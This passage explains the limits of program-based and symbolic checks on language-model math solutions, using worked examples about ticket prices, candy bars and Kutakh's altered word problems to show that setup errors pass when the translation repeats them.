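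The check works best on errors in carrying out the calculation. If a written solution to the ticket problem sets up 20 × 6 + 12 × 8 correctly but gives 215, the program prints 216 and the check rejects the solution. If the solution swaps the prices, a faithful translation swaps them too, so both give 232 and the solution passes. Suppose that 7 of the 16 solutions swap the prices, 6 are right, and 3 contain arithmetic slips. The filter removes those 3, but 232 still wins the vote by seven to six.

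A symbolic check has the same weakness. In an example from *AMTFV* (2026), a chocolate bar costs c, a vanilla bar costs c + 2, and the proposed answer is 8c + 6. The answer passes if subtracting it from the checker's own expression leaves zero. For five chocolate and three vanilla bars, that expression would be 5c + 3(c + 2), so the answer would pass. But the model has to write this expression from the story, and if it miscounts the bars the same way the solution did, the difference is still zero and the wrong answer passes.

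Translation can also go wrong, in which case a mismatch is not evidence about the solution. *VeryTrace* (2026) checks for this separately by using a language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how well a formal translation captures a written chain, whether or not the chain is correct. A high score means that the formal version matches the text, so a misreading in the text should also appear in the translation.

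A program written directly from the problem would be a more independent check. In Kutakh's test, single programs failed on seven more altered versions of the question about Allan's cannolis and corn than chain of thought did, so comparing the two would have flagged at least seven versions. But different formats can lead to the same mistake, as all three of Kutakh's did on the question about Pat's flower bed.
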